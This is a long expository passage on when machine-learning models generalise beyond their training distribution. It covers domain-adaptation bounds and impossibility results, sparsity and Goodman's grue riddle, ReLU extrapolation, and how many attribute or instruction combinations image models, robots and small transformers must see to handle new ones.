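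The divergence bound can still help where the ratio is zero. For example, the inputs might be points on a fine grid along a line, with the odd-numbered points in training and the even-numbered points in use, so that no input in use appeared in training. The only available rules are thresholds, which output 1 to the left of some cut-off and 0 to the right. Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and every interval contains nearly the same share of the odd points as of the even points, so the divergence is tiny. If one threshold is right for both sets of points, a learner can find a good approximation to it from the odd points alone.

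The divergence also depends on how a system represents its inputs. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues had already treated a good representation as crucial to learning across domains in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. Researchers later trained networks to represent source and target inputs similarly while keeping the source error low. Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, construct a counterexample showing that doing both does not guarantee a low target error.

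A flipped representation like the one in the red-pixel example could cause this. If it swaps cats and dogs after dark, and day and night scenes contain equal numbers of each, the divergence between day and night is zero. A network trained on day scenes can still get every night scene wrong. The bound still holds, because no single rule applied to that representation does well in both domains, and λ is 1.

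### Impossibility results

The divergence bound needs both a small divergence and a small λ. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that covariate shift can't replace either condition, even with a better learning algorithm, when the learner has labelled examples from the source and unlabelled examples from the target. Covariate shift means that each input has the same distribution of correct labels in both domains.

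The grid of odd and even points shows why a small λ is needed. If every odd point has the label 0 and every even point the label 1, covariate shift holds, but only because no point belongs to both domains. The divergence is tiny, and each domain has a threshold that classifies it perfectly. But a threshold learned from the odd points gets nearly all the even ones wrong.

The proof that no learner can avoid this compares two worlds. The odd points have the label 0 in both, while the even points all have the label 1 in one world and 0 in the other. The learner's examples from the even points have no labels, so it receives the same data in both worlds and has no basis for returning a different rule. Each answer it gives on an even point is right in one world and wrong in the other, so its error rates on these points in the two worlds add up to 1, and at least one of them is 50% or more. Collecting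 more data of the same kinds does not lower this bound.

The same paper shows why reweighting the training examples can't be a general remedy. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else, while all inputs in use lie between 0.9 and 1. Without reweighting, the best threshold rule outputs 1 below 0.7 and 0 above it, so it outputs 0 for every input in use. Reweighting towards the training examples between 0.9 and 1 gives a rule that outputs 1 there instead. This corrects every error if the true label in use is 1, but makes every prediction wrong if it is 0. Ben-David and colleagues make both cases consistent with covariate shift by interleaving training and test points between 0.9 and 1, and the learner can't tell which case it is in.

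The examples leave the test points out of training entirely for simplicity, but giving each one a very small training probability would not change the behaviour. The impossibility results therefore don't depend on test inputs falling outside the support of the training distribution.

Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs gets larger. This can happen even under strong assumptions about how the domains are related, and even when a small known class of rules contains one that is perfect for the target. Most of the examples can be unlabelled ones from the target, which are easier to collect. The ratio bound avoids this growth by assuming that one rule available to the learner is perfect in both domains.

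### Overlap on the features that matter

The ratio bound is flawed because it counts every set of inputs, including sets that differ only in irrelevant ways. If all the training photographs have a manufacturer's logo in one corner and the photographs in use don't, the ratio is zero even for a classifier that ignores the logo.

Aaronson and colleagues remove this defect for sparse rules, which depend on only a few features. Let each input have n features, and suppose that the true rule f and the learned rule h each depend on at most k of them. Let A be the set of features that at least one of the two rules uses, so A contains at most 2k features. If h fits

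m ≥ C · (d_k + k log n)/(rε) · log(1/(δrε))

training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error is at most ε on every test distribution whose ratio, computed on the features in A alone, is at least r. Here C is a constant and d_k is the VC dimension of the available rules on k features. All other features can change in any way.

Neither rule uses anything outside A, so whether they disagree on an input depends only on the features in A. Changing the rest of the input therefore can't change how often they disagree.

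The term k log n accounts for not knowing in advance which features matter. There are at most nᵏ ways to choose k features out of n, and the sum includes only the logarithm of that number. Doubling the number of candidate features therefore adds only about 0.7 to the sum for each feature a rule may use.

If the true rule and the learned rule both use only ear shape and snout length to distinguish cats from dogs, and these two features have the same joint distribution by day and by night, the theorem requires no night scenes in training. If the learned rule also uses brightness, training and use must overlap in brightness as well. The features have to overlap jointly, because familiar ear shapes and snout lengths could still occur in unfamiliar combinations.

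The learned rule's features count because a change in a feature that only the learned rule uses can make its answers wrong. Aaronson and colleagues explain this with an exclusive-or, the flipping rule from the red-pixel example. In their example, the true rule is f = x₁ and the learned rule is h = x₁ ⊕ x₂. If x₂ is always 0 in training and always 1 in testing, h is wrong on every test input, even when x₁, the true rule's only feature, has exactly the same distribution in both. Swapping f and h shows why the true rule's features count too.

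The learner doesn't need to know which features the true rule uses. Several rules may fit the training data, and each has a guarantee for a different family of test distributions. But to check the condition, developers need to inspect the learned rule and also know that the right answer doesn't depend on something that never varied in training.

### Grue and the choice of features

Sparsity depends on what counts as a single feature, a problem that Nelson Goodman's riddle illustrates. Goodman defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain date if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two hypotheses predict different colours for emeralds first examined later.

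The theorem appears to support the green rule over the grue rule. The green rule predicts an emerald's colour from the kind of stone alone, while the grue rule also uses the date. All the training examples come from before the date when the grue rule's prediction changes from green to blue, so the theorem gives no guarantee for that rule on later examples. It does give one for the green rule, provided that the true rule doesn't depend on the date either. If emeralds were grue, the theorem would give no guarantee for either rule.

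Goodman's answer to such appeals was that simplicity depends on which words are basic. If "bleen" means blue before the date and green afterwards, someone who starts with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words has to mention the date to define "green". Aaronson and colleagues respond by making the features part of the theory. They argue that experience arrives through distinguished features, such as separate visual and auditory channels, and that a rule is sparse relative to those features. This makes the riddle precise, but the response then depends on whatever supplies the features.

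A rule for recognising cats in photographs isn't sparse in pixels, because the shape of an ear alone depends on hundreds of them. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to "subspace juntas", rules of the form f(x) = g(Wx), where W turns the n numbers in the input into k weighted sums. For example, a rule based on a photograph's average brightness depends on every pixel but on only one weighted sum. The first layer of a neural network computes sums like these before its non-linear step. In the extended theorem, the two distributions have to overlap on the weighted sums that the true rule and the learned rule use, but they can differ in every other direction.

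This freedom requires more data. Choosing one feature out of 150,528 pixel values adds about 12, the natural logarithm of that number, to the sample bound. Choosing a direction adds a number on the order of 150,528. In general this can't be avoided, because even the simplest such rules, which test whether a weighted sum is positive, have a VC dimension of n. The function g must also be restricted. Aaronson and colleagues give an example in which g is a fixed square wave that alternates between 0 and 1. When the direction can vary, these rules have infinite VC dimension, so the bound becomes useless. They obtain a finite bound for a broad family that includes classifiers built from networks with piecewise polynomial activations.

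Weighted sums still don't resolve Goodman's riddle, because they can't reproduce an exclusive-or. Applying the theorem to a network's deeper representation might help, since a later layer may encode ear shape as one number. However, the theorem assumes the features are fixed before the labelled examples arrive. This holds for a representation learned from other data and then frozen, but not for one trained on the same labelled examples.

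### Whether learners prefer sparse or simple rules

Sample bounds also require a limited class of rules, but large networks can memorise random labels. A class that can fit every labelling of its m training inputs has a VC dimension of at least m. Even when training and use share a distribution, the bound then requires more than m examples, whatever m is. For such theorems to explain why real networks succeed, training must tend to produce rules from a much smaller set than the network can represent.

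Aaronson and colleagues tested the value of sparsity on US census data. They trained a classifier on people in California to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, then used it on people in Texas. The classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, with a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero. They varied the penalty to change how many of the 711 data columns the classifier used.

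| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies for high earners and for everyone else. The classifiers with 102 and 702 columns were almost equally accurate on held-out Californians, but on Texans the one with 102 was more than nine percentage points better. The sparsest classifier, with eight columns, wasn't the best because it lacked useful information. The experiment didn't test the theorem's condition directly, since the researchers compared the two states one feature at a time, not jointly, and nobody knows which features the true rule uses. They also imposed the sparsity themselves, with a penalty on columns that people had already chosen, so the result doesn't show that neural networks find sparse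 rules unaided.

*Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies networks and uses a different measure of simplicity. The researchers began with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. They used pictures of circles that varied in background colour, circle colour and size, with two values for each. They trained the model on four of the eight combinations, and it produced accurate pictures of the other four.

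To study why, they reduced the task to copying three numbers. A small network trained on inputs near the four familiar combinations also copied inputs near the unfamiliar ones. The researchers then trained other networks to copy the familiar inputs but give wrong outputs for the unfamiliar ones, for instance by exchanging one combination for another. These networks consistently had larger weights, measured by the sum of their squares. So the network could represent wrong rules, but they were more complex than the right one.

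This is suggestive, but copying is about as simple as a task can be, and the researchers designed every rival rule so that its errors required extra computation. The experiment can't show that the right rule is also the simplest when that rule has exceptions. In their theory, Ge and colleagues assume that the true parameter setting has the lowest complexity among those that fit the source distribution perfectly. They analyse a learner that minimises training loss plus a penalty on complexity. If the true setting is simpler than every rival by at least a fixed gap Δ, their bound on the learner's excess loss in the target domain falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. One term in the bound is proportional to 1/Δ², so halving the gap quadruples that term. If the gap can shrink to zero, they still prove a slightly slower rate, as long as settings nearly as simple as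 the true one are also very close to it.

The bound still depends on a form of overlap. It grows when the target loss is sensitive to parameter changes that hardly affect the source loss, because the training data then provide little information about the parameters that matter in use. The theorems also don't yet apply to standard networks. Swapping two hidden units changes the list of parameters but not the network's outputs or complexity, so other settings match the true one in both without being close to it. Ge and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which reversing the sign of every parameter changes nothing, and expect that grouping equivalent settings together would solve the problem.

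### What ReLU networks do far from their data

A more direct approach is to work out what a trained network computes where it has no data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) did this for feedforward networks with ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. They proved that the predictions of a two-layer network approach a straight-line function along any straight line leading away from the origin. The proof applies to an idealised network with infinitely many units, trained in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various sizes, the predictions became nearly linear just outside the training range, and a straight line explained more than 99% of their variation there.

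A network like this can't follow a curve far beyond its training data. Suppose it learns x² from examples between −3 and 3. At x = 3 the curve has height 9 and slope 6, so beyond that point the network continues approximately along the line 6x − 9. At x = 6 it predicts about 27 when the right answer is 36, and the error keeps growing as x increases.

In the same idealised setting, Xu and colleagues proved that if the true function is linear, the network learns it everywhere, even arbitrarily far from its training data, given enough examples from a distribution that covers every direction from the origin. A small cube of training data around the origin is enough because it covers every direction, although the probability ratio for distant inputs is zero. When the researchers held one input constant in training or restricted some inputs to one sign, the errors outside the training range became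 much larger. They connect this to spurious correlations. For example, if camels appear only in deserts in a collection of images, some directions are missing from the data.

Designers can also build the nonlinear part of a task into the system, so that the network only has to learn a linear step. Xu and colleagues trained networks to predict how objects move under gravity. When the inputs were masses, positions and velocities, the networks did badly on unfamiliar masses and distances. The researchers then gave the networks an extra number for each coordinate of each pair of objects, equal to mass times displacement divided by the cube of the distance. These numbers can be calculated from the original inputs, so they added no information, but they made the remaining task nearly linear, and the networks extrapolated better.

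Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue from such results, in *Exactness at Inference*, that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. A fitted approximation can be accurate where it has data, but nothing makes it accurate elsewhere. The model must be able to represent the process exactly, and the data must identify that process. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training data from three of them doesn't determine where the other 47 are. But it can learn |x| from a bounded interval around zero and extend it almost perfectly, because |x| consists of two straight lines and the interval contains part of each.

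Small errors also compound when a system applies fitted steps one after another. If each step adds an error of 0.0001 and doubles the error it receives, the total can reach about 105 after 20 steps.

The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Rocha and colleagues make. Exactness is necessary for predictions to stay correct at any distance from the training data, but most uses of a network don't require that. The census classifier certainly didn't contain the process that determines incomes, yet with 102 columns it lost less than one percentage point of accuracy between California and Texas. Rocha and colleagues reply that high accuracy on a particular shift doesn't refute their criterion, and that a counterexample would need exact agreement under a shift chosen by an adversary. That standard makes their claim close to true by definition.

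Networks don't always extrapolate in straight lines, either. Kang and colleagues, whose work Rocha and colleagues discuss, found that the outputs of networks with many inputs, such as image classifiers, tend towards a constant as the inputs become less familiar. This constant is close to the single answer that best fits the training data as a whole. Such a network's errors on distant inputs are less extreme, which may also make them harder to notice. A classifier's representation can be quite inaccurate before it misclassifies anything, because the classifier only has to put each photograph on the correct side of a boundary.

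## How many combinations of familiar attributes must be seen

An input can be new even though every part of it is familiar. For example, a classifier trained on red circles, blue circles and red squares may later receive a blue square. Researchers call success on such inputs compositional generalisation. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) studies it in sequences of operations, but the simplest case is an object with several attributes.

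The number of combinations grows so quickly with the number of attributes that no dataset can hold them all. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Uselis, Dittadi and Oh show that even LAION-400M, which contains 400 million captioned web images, lacks most pairings of common nouns and adjectives. Developers therefore need to know how many combinations a model must see to handle the ones it hasn't seen.

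### When covering every value is enough

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, give conditions under which a model needs to see few combinations. They consider a program that draws two figures, each from its own list of properties (position, shape, size and colour), and merges them into one picture. The training distribution has "compositional support" if each figure, taken separately, has every setting in training that it will have in use, even if many pairings of the two figures' settings are missing.

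Suppose the program merges the drawings by adding them, so that the picture is f(z₁, z₂) = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are the two lists of properties. For any fixed settings a and b,

f(z₁, z₂) = f(z₁, b) + f(a, z₂) − f(a, b).

In each of the three pictures on the right, at most one figure changes. If the training set contains all such pictures, it determines every other picture.

Real scenes are harder because one figure can hide part of the other. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore add a second condition, "sufficient support". In this example, for each setting of one figure, training must include enough settings of the other to reveal every pixel of the first at least once. They prove that if both conditions hold, a model that fits the training distribution perfectly is also right on every new pairing. The proof relies on some technical assumptions, such as smoothness, and on the very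 strong assumption that the model merges the parts with the same function as the true process.

The researchers scored each network by R², the share of the variation in the pictures that it explains. When training varied roughly one figure at a time, an ordinary network scored 0.948 on familiar kinds of pairing and −0.500 over all pairings, which is worse than always predicting the average picture. A network with the merging step built in scored 0.957 and 0.951 on the same two tests. When the researchers removed a range of positions from training, this network's errors appeared exactly in that range. When they let the figures appear only in nearly the same place, so that parts of one were always hidden, its score over all pairings fell to 0.589. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since a version with transparent drawings violated the second condition and still scored 0.979.

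### More images or more combinations

Most networks have no built-in merging step and must learn from data how attributes combine. To find out what kind of data this takes, Uselis and colleagues varied the number of images and the number of combinations separately. In their (n, k) framework, two attributes have n values each, and each value appears in k training combinations. The training set therefore has nk combinations, and the test set has the other n(n − k). With four colours, four shapes and k = 2, each set has eight combinations.

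The researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, with a separate linear output layer for each attribute. The datasets included coloured handwritten digits (Colored-MNIST), simple two- and three-dimensional shapes, and computer-generated animals against different backgrounds. They made the test as easy as they could, including by using test accuracy to choose when to stop training.

With n = 3 and k = 2, training included six of the nine combinations. The networks labelled these almost perfectly, but their accuracy in recognising digits fell by about 78% on new combinations, to below the one in three expected from guessing. The design of the test may explain this. Each colour appeared with two of the three digits in training, so relying on colour would steer the networks away from the third digit, which is the one paired with that colour in the test. Accuracy fell much less for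 other attributes, for instance by only 3% for the orientation of two-dimensional shapes.

Quadrupling the number of training images, with n = 3 and k = 1, still left accuracy on new combinations 60–80% below accuracy on familiar ones. More images could not have helped in this test, because each colour appeared with only one shape and nothing in the data separated the two attributes. A test on photographs of real objects, with k = 2, is better evidence, and more images didn't help there either.

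Training on more combinations improved accuracy on new ones. On Colored-MNIST with ten digits and ten colours, accuracy on new combinations was 66.0% when each digit appeared in four colours and 95.1% when it appeared in eight, with 60,000 training images in each case. Harder attributes need more combinations. With 14 irregular shapes in 14 colours, accuracy on new combinations was only 80.1%, even though each shape appeared in 13 colours during training.

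Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, found the same pattern in networks that generate images. They trained models to draw a requested shape in a requested colour. When the total number of training images was fixed, accuracy rose with the number of shape and colour combinations they covered, even though each combination had fewer images. More images per combination did not consistently improve accuracy. When each shape appeared in two colours on average, the models drew about 40% of new combinations correctly. With four colours per shape, the figure was between 59% and 100%, depending on the set-up, and with six or more it was always 100%.

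Models asked to draw a certain number of objects in a certain colour got the number right in 38.2% of new combinations when trained on a quarter of the possible combinations, and in 97.4% when trained on three quarters. But for shape and number, training on three quarters gave only 10.0% accuracy on shape and 46.4% on number. Most of these pictures contained touching objects, which the automatic scoring counted as one.

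The percentage of combinations that a model must see depends on the task. Six colours per shape are 75% of the possible combinations if there are eight colours, but 37.5% if there are 16. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) tests models that answer questions about pictures after training on 80%, 40% or 20% of the possible objects. For one dataset, whose objects have many attributes, all three percentages made the test too easy, so the researchers cut them to 10%, 5% and 1%. They suspect that many of those attributes hardly matter for the questions.

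### Representations that add up

Uselis and colleagues also examined what more combinations do to a network's representation. They call a representation linearly factored if the vector (the list of numbers) for each combination is a sum of one vector per attribute value:

u(blue, square) = u(blue) + u(square).

If this holds, three combinations determine a fourth. Suppose a network represents a red circle as (2, 1, 4), a blue circle as (5, 1, 5) and a red square as (3, 3, 1). Changing the circle from red to blue adds (3, 0, 1). The same change must turn the red square into a blue one, so

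u(blue, square) = u(blue, circle) + u(red, square) − u(red, circle) = (5, 1, 5) + (3, 3, 1) − (2, 1, 4) = (6, 3, 2).

This is the calculation that Wiedemer and colleagues' additive pictures allow, applied to a representation instead of pixels.

The flipped representation from the red-pixel example does not have this structure. It assigns 0 to a red-cornered cat and 1 to both a red-cornered dog and a yellow-cornered cat. Addition would give a yellow-cornered dog the value 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, but the exclusive-or gives it 0.

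Uselis and colleagues measured how close a real representation is to being factored. They averaged the vectors of all images that share a value, added up the averages for each combination, and computed how much of the variation these sums explain (R² again). They also fitted linear probes on images of all combinations. As the share of combinations in training grew, the networks passed through three phases, with approximate boundaries.

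| Combinations in training | Probe accuracy | Linear structure | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Below 80% | Little | About chance |
| 25–75% | About 100% | Emerging | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | About 100% | R² above 0.8 | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle phase, the representation contains the information, but an output layer trained on the familiar combinations has boundaries in the wrong place for some new ones. Training a new output layer on every combination could correct this, but developers want to avoid doing that. In the last phase, the vectors for the two attributes also become almost perpendicular.

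### Two combinations per value

Uselis and colleagues prove that if a representation is perfectly factored, k = 2 is enough to learn a linear classifier on top of it that labels all n(n − 2) new combinations correctly. For 100 colours and 100 shapes, that means training on 200 of the 10,000 combinations.

The proof arranges the training combinations in a cycle. It pairs the first colour with the first and second shapes, the second colour with the second and third shapes, and so on, until the last colour is paired with the last and first shapes. Each combination gives one equation, such as u(red) + u(circle) = (2, 1, 4), and solving the equations gives a vector for each colour and each shape. Adding a colour's vector to a shape's vector gives the vector for any new combination, from which one can construct the classifier.

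Uselis and colleagues treat the 2n equations as independent, but one is redundant, because alternately adding and subtracting them around the cycle gives 0 = 0. The theorem still holds, because the only ambiguity left is that a fixed vector can be added to every colour vector and subtracted from every shape vector, which doesn't change their sums.

The choice of training combinations matters. Suppose red and blue appear only with circles and squares, while green and yellow appear only with triangles and stars. Each color and shape appears in two combinations, but no chain of training examples connects the two groups, so the data don't show how a green circle differs from a red one.

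The theorem has three other conditions. The attribute vectors must span 2n − 1 dimensions, which is impossible if there are too many values for the size of the representation. The training set must have equally many images of each combination it includes. Most importantly, the representation must already be factored for the new combinations as well as the familiar ones. In the experiments, networks trained from scratch came close to this only when training included most of the combinations. The theorem therefore mainly helps developers who reuse a representation that a network learned from other, more varied data.

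### Whether success requires linear structure

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) consider the converse question of what the representation must look like if linear classifiers trained on a few combinations succeed on all the others.

The analysis starts from three requirements. Divisibility means that for every combination of attributes, the classifiers would assign that combination to some point in the representation space. If they would label no point both "blue" and "square", they could never recognise a blue square. Transferability means that classifiers trained on any permitted set of combinations label every combination correctly. Stability means that the probabilities they assign to each input do not depend on which permitted set they were trained on.

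For attributes with two values each, Uselis and colleagues prove that these requirements force the representation to be linearly factored, with the shifts for different attributes at right angles to each other. The proof covers two rules for choosing training sets. With m attributes, one rule permits any set of 2^(m−1) + 1 combinations, which is one more than half. The other permits any set of one combination and the m others that differ from it in a single attribute. For two colours and two shapes, both rules permit any three of the four combinations.

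The proof uses the fact that when a linear classifier can separate the training examples perfectly, gradient descent on cross-entropy loss gradually turns the boundary towards the position with the widest margin on both sides. Stability then requires every training example to lie exactly on the edge of this margin, so an object's score for "blue" can't depend on its shape. A change of colour therefore shifts the representation by the same vector for every shape, which makes the representation linear. The weights of the colour classifier point along this shift. Changing the shape doesn't change the colour score, so the shift for shape must be at right angles to the shift for colour.

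The blue square example fits this result. The shift from red to blue is (3, 0, 1) and the shift from circle to square is (1, 2, −3), so their dot product is 3 + 0 − 3 = 0. A colour classifier with weights (3, 0, 1) scores both red objects 10 and both blue objects 20.

Much of the argument depends on exact stability. If the network represented the blue square as (6.1, 3, 2), the representation would no longer be exactly factored, but the colour classifier would give it a score of 20.3 and still label it blue. Correct answers alone therefore don't require exact linearity, despite the paper's title. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation that may hold only approximately in practice. The proof also assumes that the network is frozen and only the classifiers are retrained on different sets of combinations, while developers usually train the whole network once on one dataset. It covers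 only linear classifiers, although the last layer of most networks is linear.

In the same two-valued setting, the researchers prove that linear, orthogonal structure is also sufficient for the three requirements. They show that a representation needs at least m numbers for linear classifiers to recognise every combination of m attributes, however many values each attribute has.

### How far CLIP and DINO have this structure

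CLIP is a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, and DINO is a family of networks trained on images without labels. Uselis and colleagues (2025) estimated the attribute vectors in such networks from two combinations per value, as in the theorem, and used those vectors to classify new combinations. On every dataset, the best network exceeded 90% accuracy for at least one attribute. CLIP did best on colour, and DINOv2 on attributes related to shape, but no network came close to 100% on all attributes.

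They also trained ordinary probes on the frozen representations. The table gives the probes' accuracy on new combinations of 14 irregular shapes and 14 colours when their training data included 25% or 93% of the combinations.

| Network | Linear probe, 25% | Linear probe, 93% | Non-linear probe, 25% | Non-linear probe, 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 59% | 79% | 55% | 82% |
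| DINOv1 | 60% | 80% | 67% | 92% |
| DINOv2 | 68% | 86% | 70% | 95% |
| CLIP | 61% | 76% | 64% | 84% |

Accuracy kept rising as the probes' training data became more varied, although a quarter of the combinations would have been more than enough if the representations had met the theorem's conditions. Pre-training had therefore not removed the need for varied combinations in the training data.

In the 2026 paper, sums of attribute vectors explained 40–60% of the variation in trained networks' representations, after the researchers had discarded information unrelated to the attributes. The sums explained 12–42% in a network with random weights, and the trained networks did better on every dataset. The shifts for different attributes had an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in trained networks and 0.32 in the network with random weights, where 0 means a right angle.

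Networks with more linear structure were more accurate on new combinations. This agrees with the theory but doesn't show that the structure causes the accuracy, since better training might improve both. The remaining 40–60% of the variation shows how far these networks are from the ideal the theorems describe.

### Covering every pair of instructions to a robot

Covering combinations takes much more work in robotics, where each may need its own demonstrations. *Scale Up Strategically* (2026) describes collecting demonstrations of every combination as infeasible at scale, especially on real robots. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how few combinations are enough. A simulated robot arm had to pick up one of four objects, place it in one of four containers and press one of four buttons, which makes 64 tasks.

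Any two of the three instructions have 16 possible pairs of values, which makes 48 pairs in total. Each task contains three pairs, so covering all 48 requires at least 16 tasks. Wang and colleagues chose 16 tasks that cover each pair exactly once. After training on these, the robot succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at the other 48 tasks. After training on all 64 tasks, it succeeded in 78.6%.

This result is stronger than it may seem because, when each object and container appear together only once, those two instructions determine which button to press in every training task. A robot that had learned to choose the button from the object and container would have done perfectly in training but pressed the wrong button in every new task.

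Results from other training sets support the idea that pairs matter. Among sets of the same size, success on a new task generally increased with the number of its three pairs that had appeared in training, most clearly in sets of up to 12 tasks. When demonstrations were scarce, training on the 16 chosen tasks worked better than training on all 64 with the same total number of demonstrations, since each of the 16 had four times as many.

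Including every attribute value in training was not enough. Four tasks can do this if the first object always appears with the first container and first button, the second object with the second container and second button, and so on. A robot trained this way did well on those four tasks but succeeded in only 0.4% of attempts at the others. Wang and colleagues then gave it one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, and that success rate rose to 54.7%. These tasks were no longer strictly new, but a robot trained from scratch on the same total amount of data did much worse. They conclude that the first robot had learned the movements but not which instruction should control which movement.

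The evidence from human demonstrations is much weaker. In another simulated test, people steered a robot arm through nine of 27 tasks, again covering every pair. The trained robot succeeded in 12% of attempts at the familiar tasks and 13% at the new ones. Both rates are too low to show much about generalisation.

In *Towards Generalizable Robotic Data Flywheel*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) choose step by step which combinations to demonstrate to real robots. They begin with a diagonal of a grid, such as one texture for each object shape, then test the robot on the whole grid and add demonstrations where it does worst. They report performance gains of more than 45% with five to ten times fewer demonstrations than without this strategy. Some combinations, such as irregular objects that absorb light, remained difficult even when the training data included them.

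### Where covering every pair fails

Suppose three switches control a lamp, which is on when an odd number of switches are on, so its state depends on all three. The training data contains only four settings: all switches off, and the three settings with exactly two switches on. For any two switches, these settings include all four combinations of positions. But the lamp is off in all four settings, so the rule "the lamp is always off" fits the training data and is wrong for the other four settings.

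In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025) prove a general limit of this kind for kernel models. These models learn only how to weight a fixed representation, and they approximate the behaviour of very wide networks. If inputs that share more attributes have more similar representations, a kernel model's answer to a new input is a sum of values for the single attributes and combinations of attributes which that input shares with training examples. When training covers every pair of attributes but not a particular triple, the sum includes no value for that triple.

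With only two attributes, the answer to a new pair is just one value for each part. This rules out some simple tasks. Suppose A and B belong to one group and D and E to another, and the model must say whether two items belong together. If the model has trained on none of the pairs below, its scores must satisfy

score(A, B) + score(D, E) = score(A, E) + score(D, B),

because both sides add up the same four values. But the two scores on the left should be positive, for "same group", and the two on the right negative.

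Even when a sum is the right rule, a model may learn it imperfectly. Lippl and Stachenfeld consider a task of adding the hidden values of two items, where each value ranges from −4 to 4. Training includes only pairs in which at least one item has the value 0. The model learns part of each training answer as specific to that pair, and this part is missing when the pair is new. In one case they calculate, the model's answer for every new pair is two thirds of the correct sum, so 3 + 3 comes out as 4. If training includes all pairs containing any of four suitable values instead of one, the calculated fraction rises to eight ninths. Deep networks trained on pairs of pictures also gave answers that were too close to zero, but the error was smaller when training included more pairs.

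Dependencies between attributes also determine which pairs matter. In a second task from Wang and colleagues, the robot had to put one object in any container except the one that a later instruction reserved for a second object. Each training set had 12 tasks but covered between four and 12 of the possible pairs of first object and reserved container. With fewer of these pairs, the robot succeeded less often on new tasks and put the first object in the reserved container more often. The researchers also built a version that received only the instruction for its current step. It did well when the steps were independent, but it could not learn to avoid a container that its instruction didn't mention, however many pairs the training tasks covered. They expect that longer tasks may require covering combinations of three or more instructions, though still with far fewer tasks than the full set.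 For example, with six instructions that each have four possible values, 64 tasks can cover every combination of three values, while the full set has 4,096.

Depending on how developers divide a situation into attributes, familiar values can also combine into an unfamiliar scene. Xiao and colleagues found that a robot could handle new combinations of horizontal and vertical shadow direction, but not new combinations of a lamp's position and direction. Training with a lamp on the left pointing right and a lamp on the right pointing left covers both positions and directions. But a lamp on the left pointing left leaves the object in the dark, and neither training example contains a dark scene.

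## New sequences of familiar operations in language models

Unlike the attributes of a picture, the operations in many tasks have an order, because each one works on the previous one's output. For example, sorting the letters of "cab" and then moving each letter one place forward in the alphabet gives "bcd". A language model may have learned both operations, but only in other sequences. Whether it can run them in this new sequence depends partly on how it produces its answer. A direct model outputs only the final result, so all the operations have to happen inside the network. A step-by-step model first writes out each intermediate result (here "abc"), a method researchers call chain of thought.

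Most of the experiments below train small transformers, the network design behind most language models, on artificial tasks, so the researchers know exactly which sequences the training data contain. The results show what kinds of coverage matter, but they don't establish the limits of the frontier models of late 2026.

### Substituting equivalent fragments

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, studied direct models on tasks whose operations are random lookup tables. In the simplest task, the input consists of three tokens and the output is

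t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃).

The training data never include the intermediate value f₁(x₁, x₂). Suppose this value is the same for AB and CD. If the training data contain ABE and CDE, which have the same output, as well as ABF, a model can infer that CDF has the same output as ABF.

Chang and colleagues call two fragments functionally equivalent if the training data show them in at least k shared contexts and their outputs match every time. Coverage, in this setting, is the set of inputs that a learner can reach from a training example through a chain of such substitutions. The coverage principle is that a learner relying only on substitution can't be expected to succeed outside this set. (Chen and colleagues' principle of the same name is about the probability of good responses.)

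The researchers trained a transformer from scratch on 10,000 examples of this task with 50 different tokens. Its accuracy stayed at the chance level of 2% on inputs outside the coverage. Inside the coverage, it improved faster on inputs supported by more shared contexts. With 5,000 training examples, the coverage already included every test input that combined familiar steps, if one shared context counted as enough evidence. But the model needed about 20,000 examples, roughly a third of all such inputs, to get them all right.

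### Why two-step tasks need so much data

With n tokens, the first step has n² possible pairs. Because f₁ is random, each pair has to appear in training, so the data must grow at least as fast as n².

Requiring more shared contexts raises this amount, and a rough calculation shows by how much. With N training examples, each pair appears with about m = N/n² different third tokens, and two pairs share about m²/n of these. When that number is below 1, the probability that two pairs share k contexts is roughly (m²/n)ᵏ. About n pairs lead to the same intermediate value, so a pair can expect at least one usable partner once n(m²/n)ᵏ reaches 1. Solving for N gives

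N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k),

which is the rate that Chang and colleagues prove, up to logarithmic factors. The exponent is 2 for one shared context and 2.25 for two, and it approaches 2.5 as k grows.

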